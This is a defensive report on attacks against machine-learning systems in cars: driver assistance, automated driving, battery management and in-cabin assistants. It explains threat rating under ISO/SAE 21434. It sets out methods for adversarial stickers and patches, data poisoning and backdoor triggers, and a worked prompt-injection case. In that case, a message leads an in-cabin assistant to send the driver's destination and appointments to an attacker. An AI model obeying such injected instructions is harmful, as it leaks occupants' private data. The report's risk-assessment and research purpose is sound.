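# Attacks on machine learning in cars: which threats matter for driver assistance, automated driving, battery management and in-cabin assistants

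## The four systems and the ways to attack them

In machine learning, engineers collect examples instead of writing out a program's rules, and an algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's parameters or weights, until the model's outputs fit those examples. Cars use such models in four systems that matter to an attacker. Driver assistance steers, brakes or warns while a person supervises. Automated driving controls the car without constant supervision. A battery management system estimates how full an electric car's battery is and how much it has aged. An in-cabin assistant is a generative language model that talks with the people in the car and may operate some of the car's functions.

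Nobody wrote the rules inside these models, so nobody can find mistakes by reading through them. An attacker can look for inputs or training data that make the models fail. *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (Dede, Naydenov and colleagues, 2021), a report from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the European Commission's research centre, warned that this threat adds to the older problem of hacking the car's electronics.

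### Driving software

SAE International, an engineering body, sorts driving automation into levels. Driver assistance covers levels 1 and 2, where the driver must watch the road the whole time. Automated driving covers levels 3 to 5. At level 3, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no driver within set conditions, such as a mapped part of a city, and a level 5 car has no such limits.

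For about two decades, developers built both kinds of system as a chain of modules. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the usual order. Localisation matches sensor readings to a map to work out where the car is. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will be over the next few seconds, planning picks a path among them, and control converts the path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, judge that AI is predominant in localisation, perception and planning, and somewhat less so in control.

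An end-to-end model replaces most of that chain with one network. It computes steering and acceleration from camera images, the car's own motion and the desired route. Some designs also use radar, lidar or sound. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, training commonly has two stages. The network first learns to copy human drivers from fleet recordings. Engineers then look for situations where it drives badly, add rare and simulated ones, and reward the model for safer outcomes. Tesla switched to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network.

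Vision-language models, which connect images with text, also bring in general knowledge. Vision-language-action models produce driving actions as well. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the American robotaxi company Waymo calls vision-language models too slow for real-time control and weak on spatial awareness, so it uses them only for hints about unusual scenes. For example, a model might suggest turning round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, even if the lane beside it is clear.

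Attackers have different targets in these designs. In a chain of modules, a misread sign is one wrong entry in a list that engineers can inspect, and it may conflict with the output of other modules. A pure end-to-end network doesn't have to produce such a list, so an attacker can try directly to make it output a wrong path. A model that reads text might also, in principle, treat writing on a roadside object as an instruction.

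By late 2026 all three designs were in production cars or about to be. Tesla's end-to-end software was in wide use under driver supervision. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, planned to start sending its second-generation vision-language-action model to owners in late March, according to Monika's *XPENG to begin full-scale second-gen VLA push in late March*. TechNode's *Volkswagen becomes launch customer for XPeng's VLA 2.0 model* (2026) reports that Volkswagen is the model's first customer. Mercedes-Benz was only starting in the United States, where Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, dates early access to its MB.Drive Assist Pro to December 2026 in selected Californian cities, with a wider release during 2027. Mercedes sells it as "Level 2++", a trade label for level 2 software that follows a whole route through city traffic while the driver remains responsible. Rivian's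 comparable system was still in closed testing.

By late 2026, level 3 systems had nearly disappeared from new cars in Europe and the United States, so automated driving there mostly meant robotaxis. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that the refreshed S-Class and EQS come without Drive Pilot, the level 3 system that Mercedes had offered in Germany since May 2022, and that a successor has no release date. The American version worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. FleetPoint's *BMW and Mercedes are pausing eyes-off Level 3 autonomy* reports that BMW has also dropped its level 3 system from the 7 Series.

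The Mercedes system is fairly typical of current driver assistance. It uses ten cameras, five radars, twelve ultrasonic sensors and the navigation route. NVIDIA supplies the software and trains its models in data centres on recordings of human driving and on simulated miles. The models then run on a computer in the car. The driver and a second, conventional software stack running in parallel both check the output. The driver can help only if he notices the mistake in time. NVIDIA describes the second stack as having its own perception and planning, which gives some protection against an attack tuned to the end-to-end model, but less if both stacks depend on the camera under attack.

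A Waymo robotaxi takes in camera, lidar and radar data along with a detailed map. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses the sensor data, a slower vision-language model that runs alongside it, and a decoder that turns both outputs into forecasts and a planned path. The full models are too big for a car, so engineers install smaller "student" models trained to imitate them. Most of the training data now comes from the driverless fleet. A critic model flags poor driving, other software generates better alternatives, and Waymo tests the retrained driving software in simulation before releasing it.

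Waymo's cars have no human driver to check them, so the company adds what it calls an independent validation layer, which tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, defended this approach in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) by saying that even the best models "still hallucinate". It is less clear how much the layer helps against an attacker. It can reject a path that runs into a pedestrian whom the car has detected. If an attack stops the car from detecting the pedestrian, the layer needs another source of information to catch the error. Waymo writes that the main model's list of objects and road features supports the validation, which suggests that the model and the layer share at least some information about the road.

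### Batteries and assistants

A battery management system reads cell voltages, current and temperature. From these it estimates state of charge, the share of usable energy left now, and state of health, usually the present capacity divided by the capacity when new. No sensor measures either one directly. The simple method for state of charge adds up the current that flows in and out:

charge now = charge at start − (current × time) / capacity

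Adding up the current that flows in and out of a battery gives an estimate of its charge, but small sensor errors accumulate and the battery's capacity shrinks with age. Engineers therefore correct the estimate with an electrical model of the cell or with a neural network trained to estimate charge and ageing from past voltage, current and temperature. The training data comes from cells that laboratories charge and discharge thousands of times, and sometimes from cars in use. The charge estimate has to run on a small controller in the car, while estimates of battery health can run in the cloud, where a manufacturer can compare many cars. The system usually also has fixed limits on voltage, current and temperature, and disconnects the battery when one is exceeded, whatever the model outputs. Carmakers seldom publish which method a car uses, so it is hard to tell how far trained estimators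 have replaced the older formulas.

Legal 500's *Auto AI Moves From Pilot To Production* (2026) reports that carmakers are integrating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, into their in-cabin assistants. Such a model takes in what the occupants say, usually transcribed by speech recognition, along with the carmaker's standing instructions and often material fetched on request, such as a web page, a calendar entry, a message or a page of the manual. It produces speech and, in many designs, structured requests to other software, such as one to set the cabin temperature. The large model generally runs in a provider's data centre, with a smaller one in the car for simple commands or areas without coverage. The provider trains the large model on enormous quantities of general text, and the carmaker adapts it with instructions or further training. The model's requests should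 pass through ordinary code that accepts only listed functions and may ask the occupant to confirm. Its spoken answers are much harder to check, because there are no physical limits to check a sentence against.

### The attacks

Security engineers classify harm by which of three properties it affects: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and outputs stay correct) and availability (the system works when someone needs it). The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), now in its second edition, maps twelve types of attack to these properties and lists the capabilities each attack requires.

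An attacker's options depend on what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its structure and weights and can calculate how each input affects the output. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs. They can send many queries and learn from the answers, or develop an attack on a similar model of their own, which may also work on the target. An attacker at the roadside has even less information, because they see only whether the car brakes.

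**Evasion.** Here the attacker leaves the model alone and changes what it receives: stickers on a stop sign, paint on the road. Call the model f, an ordinary input x and its correct output y. The attacker looks for a change d that satisfies

f(x + d) ≠ y, with each part of d no larger than a small limit ε.

The altered input x + d is called an adversarial example. Some attackers accept any wrong output, while others want a particular one, such as a higher speed limit.

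*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, 2015) gives the standard explanation of why a small d can be enough, which is that many tiny changes add up. A linear model, for example, multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results into a score. For a grey image 100 pixels wide and 100 high, it has 10,000 inputs, each a brightness from 0 to 1. If the weights average 0.05 in size and the attacker shifts every pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction lowers the score, each shift lowers it by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 on average, and all 10,000 together lower it by 5. If the model reports a stop sign whenever the score is above zero, an image that scored 3 now scores −2, and the model no longer reports the sign.

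Random noise of the same size barely moves the score, because most of the changes cancel out. With every weight at 0.05 in magnitude, the typical shift is 0.0005 × √10,000, or 0.05, a hundredth of what the attacker achieved. So a model can cope with drizzle and sensor noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the direction of each change. With the same weights and step size, an attack has less effect on a model with fewer inputs. A battery estimator that reads voltage, current and temperature over 100 time steps has only 300 inputs, so its score would move by 0.15. This comparison is rough, since small models tend to have larger weights.

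Deep networks often respond almost linearly to small changes in their input, so a white-box attacker can use gradients, which are also used to train the networks, to find the change that increases the error most. On the road, the attacker can't edit individual pixels in the camera image but can place a sticker, which changes a few pixels a lot. The sticker has to work from many distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker searches for the pattern that increases the error most on average across those views.

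**Poisoning and backdoors.** Poisoning happens during training. AISI Japan separates data poisoning, in which the attacker adds examples to the training set, from model poisoning, in which the attacker alters the training program or the model itself, or distributes a tampered model for others to build on. Tampered models matter to carmakers because, as Dede and colleagues note, third-party pre-trained models are now part of their supply chain. Poisoning may make a model worse in general. It may also plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger the attacker has chosen, such as a particular mark on a sign or a particular phrase. Without the trigger, the model works normally and can pass its tests. The catalogue has no separate entry for backdoors.

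In **model extraction**, the attacker copies the model's function or parameters. AISI Japan uses the term more narrowly, for copying a model by sending it many inputs and studying the outputs. The attacker may also read the parameters from the device. The catalogue lists some physical methods of doing this under side-channel attacks, which observe or interfere with the hardware while the model runs. A copy saves a competitor years of work. It can also turn a black-box attacker into a white-box one, who can then prepare evasion attacks at home.

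**Personal-information inference.** A model can reveal facts about the people in its training data. Wallace Ruiz describes two forms of inference in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*. Membership inference uses the model's confidence to tell whether a particular person or record was in the training set. Model inversion repeatedly adjusts an input to raise that confidence until the input resembles part of the training data. Other forms recover a single attribute or extract memorised text from a language model. If cars send training updates to a server instead of raw recordings, those updates can also reveal personal information.

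**Prompt injection.** A language model receives its maker's instructions and all other text in one stream, and it cannot reliably tell which text to follow as instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker speaks or types to the assistant, and may well be the car's owner trying to get around the assistant's restrictions. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the assistant will read later, such as a web page or an incoming message, and the car's occupants may not notice. AISI Japan links prompt injection to nine kinds of impact, more than any other attack it lists, including leaked inputs, corrupted internal data and unwanted refusals. It also lists images as a way to deliver the injected instructions, which matters for driving models that read text.

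| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Property it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Influence over what a sensor or microphone picks up; internals or many queries help | Integrity, sometimes availability |
| Poisoning | A way into the training data, the training program or a supplied model | Mostly integrity; some variants break confidentiality or availability |
| Backdoor | The same as poisoning, and later a chance to show the trigger | Integrity |
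| Model extraction | Many queries with visible outputs, or physical access to the device | Confidentiality |
| Personal-information inference | Outputs, parameters or training updates | Confidentiality |
| Prompt injection | Any text, speech or image that the language model reads | All three |

Two smaller entries in the catalogue also apply to cars. An energy-latency attack feeds the model inputs that take unusually long to process, which is an availability problem for any system that has to react within a fraction of a second. Knowledge poisoning plants false content in the store where a language model looks up information, so that the model repeats it without being instructed to.

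### Attacking the model and attacking the computer around it

Someone who breaks into a car's internal network can send the brakes a false command. The car stops just as it might after a successful evasion attack, but no model has made a mistake. Someone who steals a model file from a supplier's server gets the same result as a model extraction attack, but does so through an ordinary server vulnerability. AISI Japan leaves such theft out of its catalogue because it neither interferes with training or inference nor manipulates the model's inputs or outputs. Wallace Ruiz counts any breach of the parameters' confidentiality as model theft and divides it into AI-specific and IT-specific routes. Counts of model theft can therefore differ considerably depending on the definition used.

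As a workable test, an attack does not exploit learning if it would succeed just as well against a conventional program that does the same job as the trained model. By this test, a falsified speed message is an ordinary intrusion. So are many false sensor readings in a battery, which mislead a formula as readily as a neural network. Stickers that make a model mistake one sign for another, while people still see the original, depend on what the model has learned.

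Some cases fall between attacks on machine learning and ordinary attacks. AISI Japan includes code injection, in which an attacker hides executable code in a model file and the code runs when the system loads it. The model file only carries the code, so the attack would count as malware under the test. Fake laser echoes that make a lidar detect a wall would fool almost any software, but an attacker who arranges a few echoes so that one network mistakes them for a car is exploiting that network. An attacker may also combine the two kinds of attack, breaking into a training server by ordinary means and then poisoning the data on it.

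The two kinds of attack need different defences. Cryptographic signatures on messages and files stop a forged brake command or a swapped model, but they do not protect against a sticker, because the camera sends a genuine picture of it. Retraining a model to resist stickers does not make the server any more secure. A threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), the procedure carmakers use to rate such dangers, has to cover both kinds of attack.

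## How threat analyses assign attacks to systems

Carmakers usually follow ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 international standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, when they carry out a threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The standard isn't specific to any technology, so analysts follow the same steps for a door lock as for a neural network.

### The steps of a TARA

The analyst defines the system and lists its assets, which are the components or data whose confidentiality, integrity or availability matters. A damage scenario describes what happens to road users if an asset loses one of those properties. For example, a car brakes hard on a motorway for no reason and the car behind hits it. A threat scenario describes how the asset loses that property, such as when someone forges the messages that command the brakes. An attack path lists the steps an attacker takes to do this, such as breaking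 into the entertainment unit over the internet and moving from it to the brake network.

The analyst then rates the damage scenario's impact on safety, finances, operation and privacy from negligible to severe, and the feasibility of each attack path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, the scenario normally takes the feasibility rating of the easiest path. A matrix combines impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, and the company decides whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

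Feasibility is the hardest part to rate. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, compare the three methods that the standard offers as examples. The simplest looks only at where the attacker has to be. An attack over a network rates high, one from an adjacent network medium, one that needs local access low, and one that needs physical access very low. Another method uses a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security engineers use to score software flaws. The third, called attack potential, adds up points for what the attacker needs:

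| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

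A sum of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

### What regulators require

UN Regulation 155, introduced in 2021, requires manufacturers to carry out a risk assessment. It applies in the EU, Japan and South Korea, among other markets. A manufacturer needs a certificate for the way it manages cybersecurity across a vehicle's life, and each vehicle type then needs its own approval (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, 2025). For that approval, the manufacturer has to explain, among other things, the results of the risk assessment, the countermeasures based on it and the tests of those countermeasures (Mizoguchi and Sakurai, *Cybersecurity and Safety Argument of Vehicle Systems using AI*, 2024). EU governments have also assessed the sector as a whole in the NIS Cooperation Group's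 *Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026), a joint risk assessment of these vehicles and their supply chains under the EU's main cybersecurity directive.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, covers AI in cars but deals mainly with safety. Wooderson, Ward and Nakanishi (2025) explain in *The Interaction between “Artificial Intelligence” and “the Safety and Security of Cyber Physical Systems”* that engineers first design a safety-related system under the older standard ISO 26262, then apply ISO/PAS 8800 to any element they build with AI. The engineers must then argue that errors in the element's output leave no unreasonable risk. This argument is also useful against attacks, because a car that tolerates a wrong output may also tolerate one that an attacker caused.

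Article 15 of the EU AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples in high-risk AI systems. Mizoguchi and Sakurai take these requirements to bind AI that drives a car. For cars under EU type approval, however, the Act as adopted applies them only indirectly, through later vehicle legislation that the Commission must write with them in mind. It may also be difficult to decide which parts of a car they should cover, because the Act uses the term "safety components". Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that EU rules for machinery and lifts use that term for parts the product can run without, whereas nearly everything safety-relevant in a self-driving car is also necessary for driving. For other products, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law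 Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So in late 2026, Regulation 155 was the only one of the three that could by itself keep a car off the market because of a poor threat analysis.

### Where learned models fit badly

A TARA is easiest to apply when the attacker gets into the car's electronics. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign doesn't do that, but the analyst still has to decide which asset has lost which property. The best answer is probably that the model's output has lost integrity. Mizoguchi and Sakurai write that analysts should either assign confidentiality, integrity or availability to each AI threat or build a procedure on other categories.

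The sticker also has no obvious place in the method that rates attacks by position. An analyst who classes it as physical access must rate it very low, whatever model is behind the camera, while one who classes it as adjacent access would rate it medium. Physical attacks also rate very low under the CVSS formula. Breier and Hou calculate that they cannot score above 0.91, and every score up to 1.05 counts as very low. They write about people probing chips, but the same limit would apply to any sticker classed as physical.

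Attack potential avoids that limit, but its result can change when somebody publishes an attack. Breier and Hou give the example of an electromagnetic pulse that makes a car's computer skip the check on its start-up software. The first attacker needs months to find the right position and timing, which brings the sum to 27 points, or very low feasibility. For a follower with the published method and a spare unit, the sum is 11 points, or high feasibility, even though the car is the same. Breier and Hou recommend rating every such step for the follower, because cars stay in service for well over a decade and methods spread in that time. The argument seems at least as strong for machine learning, where a follower may be able to download the attack code.

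Model extraction is rated as having almost no impact under ISO/SAE 21434, because the standard rates harm to road users and a competitor who copies a battery model harms only the manufacturer. The rating can be higher if the company adds a category for its own losses, which the standard permits, or if the analyst treats the copy as a step towards an attack on the road. An analyst who draws the boundary around the car's electronics can miss poisoning altogether, because the training data is held in a data centre or at a supplier and so is never listed as an asset.

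### Published assignments

Dede and colleagues worked from a survey of research and had outside experts, including one from the supplier Continental, review the result. Their tables link eight functions, such as lane keeping, to 13 smaller tasks, and link those tasks to sensors and AI techniques. Collision avoidance depends on seven of the tasks, while traffic sign recognition depends on two. The tables help an analyst trace which functions an error in one task could affect, though they don't list attacks.

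The attacks appear in five hypothetical scenarios, with ratings for impact and for how far the damage would spread:

| Scenario | Impact | Spread to other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Altered signs or lane markings | Medium to high | Low |
| Small changes to the planner's input, through a hacked head unit | High | High |
| Poisoned training data for stop signs | High | Medium |
| Tampered model sent out from the carmaker's servers | High to crucial | High |
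| Jammed sensors or false satellite positions | High to crucial | High |

The poisoning scenario is the most specific to machine learning, whereas jamming would disrupt conventional software just as well. In the poisoning scenario, the attacker puts up signs that resemble stop signs but plainly aren't. Cars stop at them and report an anomaly, and a human reviewer labels the signs as harmless. After the next model update, the attacker alters real stop signs to look like the harmless ones. The attacker doesn't have to break into a computer, because the carmaker's own process for correcting errors introduces the poisoned data. Dede and colleagues don't rate how difficult any of the five attacks would be, so the scenarios cover only half of what a TARA needs.

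A 2023 Japanese study by Takeuchi and colleagues took the difficulty of attacks into account. Mizoguchi and Sakurai summarise it in a two-page conference paper that was not peer reviewed. Takeuchi and colleagues modelled a driver-assistance system and looked for AI threats in the three parts that use AI: recognition, sensor data fusion and the calculation of control values. They then assigned a security property to each threat. Adversarial examples fed to the recognition part received a high risk value because they affect safety and are comparatively easy to carry out. The researchers also counted extraction (theft) of the recognition model as a threat because, although it does not affect safety on its own, it helps attackers carry out evasion attacks, which do.

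The only published table that covers all four systems appears to be by Wooderson and colleagues, who work for the instrument maker HORIBA and its vehicle-testing company HORIBA MIRA. For each system, they give one example function and name possible attacks, but they don't rate the attacks or explain how they chose them.

| System | Dede and colleagues | Takeuchi and colleagues | Wooderson and colleagues |
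|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | Evasion, poisoning | Evasion, model extraction | Evasion |
| Automated driving | Evasion, poisoning | Not covered | Evasion, poisoning |
| Battery management | Not covered | Not covered | Poisoning, model extraction |
| In-cabin assistant | Not covered | Not covered | Personal-information inference |

The scenarios of Dede and colleagues don't separate driver assistance from automated driving, so their entries appear in both rows. An attack missing from a row may still be possible. Wooderson and colleagues list no poisoning for driver assistance, but their article cites an experiment with a backdoor in lane detection, which many driver-assistance systems use. They also don't list prompt injection for the in-cabin assistant, although they name generative AI there. The battery and assistant entries have the weakest support in the table because they rest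 on this article alone.

Grosse and Alahi (2024) looked only at driving, but in more depth. For *A qualitative AI security risk assessment of autonomous vehicles*, they reviewed more than 170 papers and rated attacks by exposure and severity. They call for more realistic evaluations and for more research on attacks during training and on whole systems.

### Six questions that produce an assignment

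An analyst can also assign attacks to a system based on its properties. For *ASRA-Q* (Yajima, Inui and colleagues, 2023), security experts identified the conditions that each attack on machine learning needs, so that developers without that expertise could assess their own systems by answering questions. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) uses a similar questionnaire for any kind of machine-learning system, which the owner completes with one particular attacker in mind, such as a customer or an employee.

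For cars, six questions cover most of the ground. The answers below describe typical designs, and a particular car may differ.

| Question | Driver assistance | Automated driving | Battery management | In-cabin assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders reach the input? | Yes, from the roadside | Yes, though they may have to fool several kinds of sensor | Rarely, since the sensors are inside the battery pack | Yes, through speech, messages and web pages |
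| Who can alter the training data? | Suppliers, staff, people who stage scenes for fleet cars | The same | Test laboratories, suppliers, sometimes owners | The model's provider, the carmaker, people whose text they collect |
| Is the model worth copying? | Yes, for rivals and for preparing evasion | Yes, for the same reasons | Yes, because the cell tests behind it take so long | Mainly the large model, which stays in a data centre |
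| Does it hold personal data? | Possibly, from street recordings | Possibly, from street recordings | Driving and charging habits, if it learned from cars in use | Possibly, if it learned from conversations; it also reads messages and calendars |
| What harm follows? | A collision | A collision, or a stopped fleet | Wrong range, warranty and resale losses | Leaked data, unwanted actions, distraction |
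| Does anything independent check the output? | The driver, if attentive | Other sensors and validation software | Fixed limits on voltage, current and temperature | Code that restricts its functions, but little for its speech |

If outsiders can reach a system's inputs, the relevant attack is evasion or, for a language model, prompt injection. If they can alter its training data, the relevant attacks are poisoning and backdoors. Valuable models are targets for extraction, and personal data is a target for inference attacks. The last two questions concern how much a successful attack matters. They explain why the battery system is probably the hardest of the four to turn into a physical danger, even though its model is no more robust than the others.

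The answers to these questions can change with a software update. For example, if an update connects the in-cabin assistant to the owner's email, anyone who knows the address can then send input to the assistant.

### Three cases worked through

All the ratings in these cases are illustrative. The risk value for a severe impact rises from 2 at very low feasibility to 5 at high feasibility. For a major impact, it rises from 1 to 4 over the same range.

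An attacker can alter a speed sign to mislead a driver-assistance system that reads speed limits and adjusts the car's speed to them. The asset is the speed limit the system acts on, and the attack threatens its integrity. In the damage scenario, which has a severe impact, the car speeds up in a town and hits a pedestrian before the driver reacts. In the threat scenario, the recognition model reports a higher limit than the sign shows. The attacker develops the alteration on a similar model, tests it and applies it to a sign.

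**A poisoned battery dataset.** The asset is the data that trains a state-of-health estimator. Someone at a test laboratory changes the records for one type of cell so that the estimator overstates its health. Owners get less range than the car indicates, buyers overpay for used cars, and the manufacturer faces claims. The financial impact is major, but the safety impact is small as long as the fixed limits still disconnect the battery. An owner could also falsify the data that their own car sends, but one car barely influences a model trained on thousands. An attack by an expert with restricted information who spends six months gaining control of many cars scores 26 points, so its feasibility is very low.

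An attacker can use an injected instruction against an in-cabin assistant that reads incoming messages and sends replies. The assets at risk are the occupants' private data and their control over what the assistant does. The attacker sends a message that contains an instruction, and when the driver asks the assistant to read it, the assistant replies to the attacker with the car's destination and the day's appointments, which is a major privacy impact.

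| | Sign, first attacker | Sign, follower | Battery data, insider | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum and feasibility | 24, low | 5, high | 21, low | 5, high |
| Impact | Severe | Severe | Major | Major |
| Risk | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 |

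Publication alone raises the sign's risk from 3 to 5. An analyst who used the position method and classified the sign as a physical attack would rate the risk 2. The two methods agree on the injected instruction because the message comes over a network, which automatically rates high.

Knowledge and the window of opportunity account for 11 of the battery's 21 points, and both depend on who has access to the data. If the carmaker trained on a public collection to which anyone could contribute, those 11 points would disappear. The sum would fall to 10 and the feasibility would become high.

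The assistant's score also doesn't reflect that the same injected text may work on one attempt and fail on the next, because the point system has no entry for success rate. Breier and Hou count the repeatability of a hardware attack under elapsed time, and an analyst could do the same for injected text. An attacker who can send a hundred messages at no cost doesn't need each one to work. The attack becomes harder if the driver has to confirm each reply.

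### Judgement and evidence

Another analyst could defend different points for nearly every factor in those cases. *A Cybersecurity Risk Analysis Framework for Systems with Artificial Intelligence Components* (2024) criticizes most approaches to AI risk for remaining qualitative and going no further than risk matrices, despite their well-known shortcomings. People in the car industry have similar doubts. Breier and Hou cite Greiner and colleagues, who report that attack-potential ratings are inconsistent and often don't reflect reality, and that analysts interpret the window of opportunity very differently. On this view, a table of attacks and systems is a record of some experts' beliefs rather than a set of measurements.

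Some researchers have tried to measure risk rather than rely on judgment. Shapira and colleagues estimate each attack's chance of success from published results. Chakraborty and Chen (2024), in *How Risky Are Cyber Security Threats Against Autonomous Vehicles?*, computed risk scores for physical attacks on perception and ranked them. Their full report, UC ITS's *Risk Assessment for Security Threats and Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicles*, explains that an attack with a high success rate may still be too conspicuous, expensive or awkward to set up for anyone to bother. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured the damage to driving models and the attacker's effort. They couldn't reduce the effort to a single value, so they report four values that the reader has to interpret separately.

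Testers can also check an attack path directly. Yang and colleagues used language models to generate attack paths for four automotive projects. Penetration testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, confirmed 11 of the paths, and the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed the flaws. This is good evidence that analysis on paper can find real weaknesses, but it doesn't show how often criminals would use them. Before such tests exist, Breier and Hou say, an analyst should assume a component has no resistance to an attack until someone produces evidence that it does.

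The objection is right about the numbers. A risk of 4 for an assistant and 3 for a sign doesn't establish that the assistant is the more dangerous of the two, and no published data on how often attackers try either would settle it. The assignments are still useful for deciding what to test, provided that each one comes with a note of the evidence behind it. Fernández Llorca and colleagues provide a scale for that, with four levels of concreteness:

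| Level | What researchers or attackers have shown |
|---|---|
| I | The attack works on a type of model that cars use, but on an unrelated task such as face detection |
| II | It works on a driving task, such as classifying traffic signs |
| III | It works in a vehicle or a similar testbed, under safe conditions |
| IV | It affects a vehicle on the road |

The scale was written for driving, but it also applies to battery management and in-cabin assistants. An attack on a battery estimator that uses recorded cell data would be at level II, and one on an assistant in a parked test car would be at level III. The levels measure how close a demonstration is to ordinary traffic, not how harmful or likely an attack is. Attacks don't have to pass through the levels in order, since a flaw can appear on the road before anyone has studied it in a laboratory.

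Most attacks in Fernández Llorca and colleagues' selection of published work up to 2024 are at level II. Five of the six poisoning and backdoor attacks are at that level, and the sixth reached level III on a small test vehicle. Of the seven evasion entries, four are at level II and one, with altered traffic signs, is at level III. The other two involve cars on the road, but the researchers consider both probably benign, meaning that the vision systems failed without an attacker.

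## Laboratory experiments that alter what driving models see

Researchers can attack a driving model in a dataset, in a simulator or on a small vehicle without endangering anyone, so most of the evidence on evasion comes from such tests. In a dataset, they feed the model recorded images that already contain the alteration. A simulator also lets the car respond, so each mistake changes what the camera records next. A small vehicle adds real light, a real lens and a printed object. These tests can establish that a model has a weakness, but not that a production car would act on it, because a production car has more software between the model and the brakes, and researchers usually attack a public model rather than the carmaker's own.

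### How an altered object keeps working as the car approaches

In 2018 Anish Athalye and colleagues published the usual way to find a pattern that works from many views, expectation over transformation. Let t be a random change of view, such as a different distance, angle or brightness, and let L measure how far the model's output is from the output y′ that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the change d that makes

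average over t of L(f(t(x + d)), y′)

as small as possible. A program draws the current pattern in a batch of random views, calculates how a change to each part of the pattern would affect L in each view, averages the results and adjusts the pattern slightly. Over many rounds, details that help in only one view cancel out, and those that help in most views remain. ShapeShifter, an early attack described by Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, used this method on stop signs. An object detector consistently took the altered signs for other things under physical conditions.

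The pattern also has to still work once printed, so attackers often add a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2026) found in *Cheating Stereo Matching* that their attack became slightly stronger without this penalty, which suggests that purely digital results overstate what a printed object can do. Zheng (2024) argues in *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation* that flat patches work poorly over a wide range of angles and distances, and instead covers the whole surface of a car with a pattern.

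A white-box attacker can run this search on the target itself, but a black-box attacker may have to run it on a similar model and hope that the pattern transfers. Patterns often transfer because, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained in 2015, models that learn the same task from similar data end up with similar weights, so a change that lowers one model's score tends to lower another's. Attackers can improve their chances by optimising against several models at once, which favours changes that don't depend on the details of any one model. Transfer is less reliable when the target uses other sensors or a very different design.

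### Signs, pedestrians and vehicles

Sign recognition has the longest history of physical attacks. *SwitchPatch* (2025) traces it back to Eykholt and colleagues, whose graffiti-like patches made a classifier read a sign as a different one of their choice. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a stronger experiment, which used an image generator to change a sign's appearance. The researchers filmed altered signs at different distances, angles and light levels, and tested how well the attack transferred across six object detectors. In the transfer test, the attack with an altered speed-limit sign succeeded 84% of the time against one detector, Faster R-CNN.

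Success rates in these experiments depend heavily on the set-up. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports a rate close to 80% for patches along the edge of a sign, but the attacker had white-box access to the model and the signs were printed on A4 paper. The rate was similar across viewing angles and fell as distance increased. Because the printed signs were much smaller than real ones, the tested distances don't correspond directly to distances on a road.

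*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports an even higher figure, with the attack hiding the vehicle in every physical test image. The vehicle was an 18-centimetre plastic model in front of a whiteboard, in near darkness, and there were too few images to calculate the usual accuracy measure. The result makes it plausible that the camouflage works outside a computer, but it provides very little evidence about a full-sized car in daylight.

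In a small experiment for *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a printed patch on the chest while a vehicle recorded the scene. The detector missed the pedestrian. When the same person held a blank sheet, the detector reported a person with confidence above 0.9, so the printed pattern caused the failure, not the paper covering part of the body.

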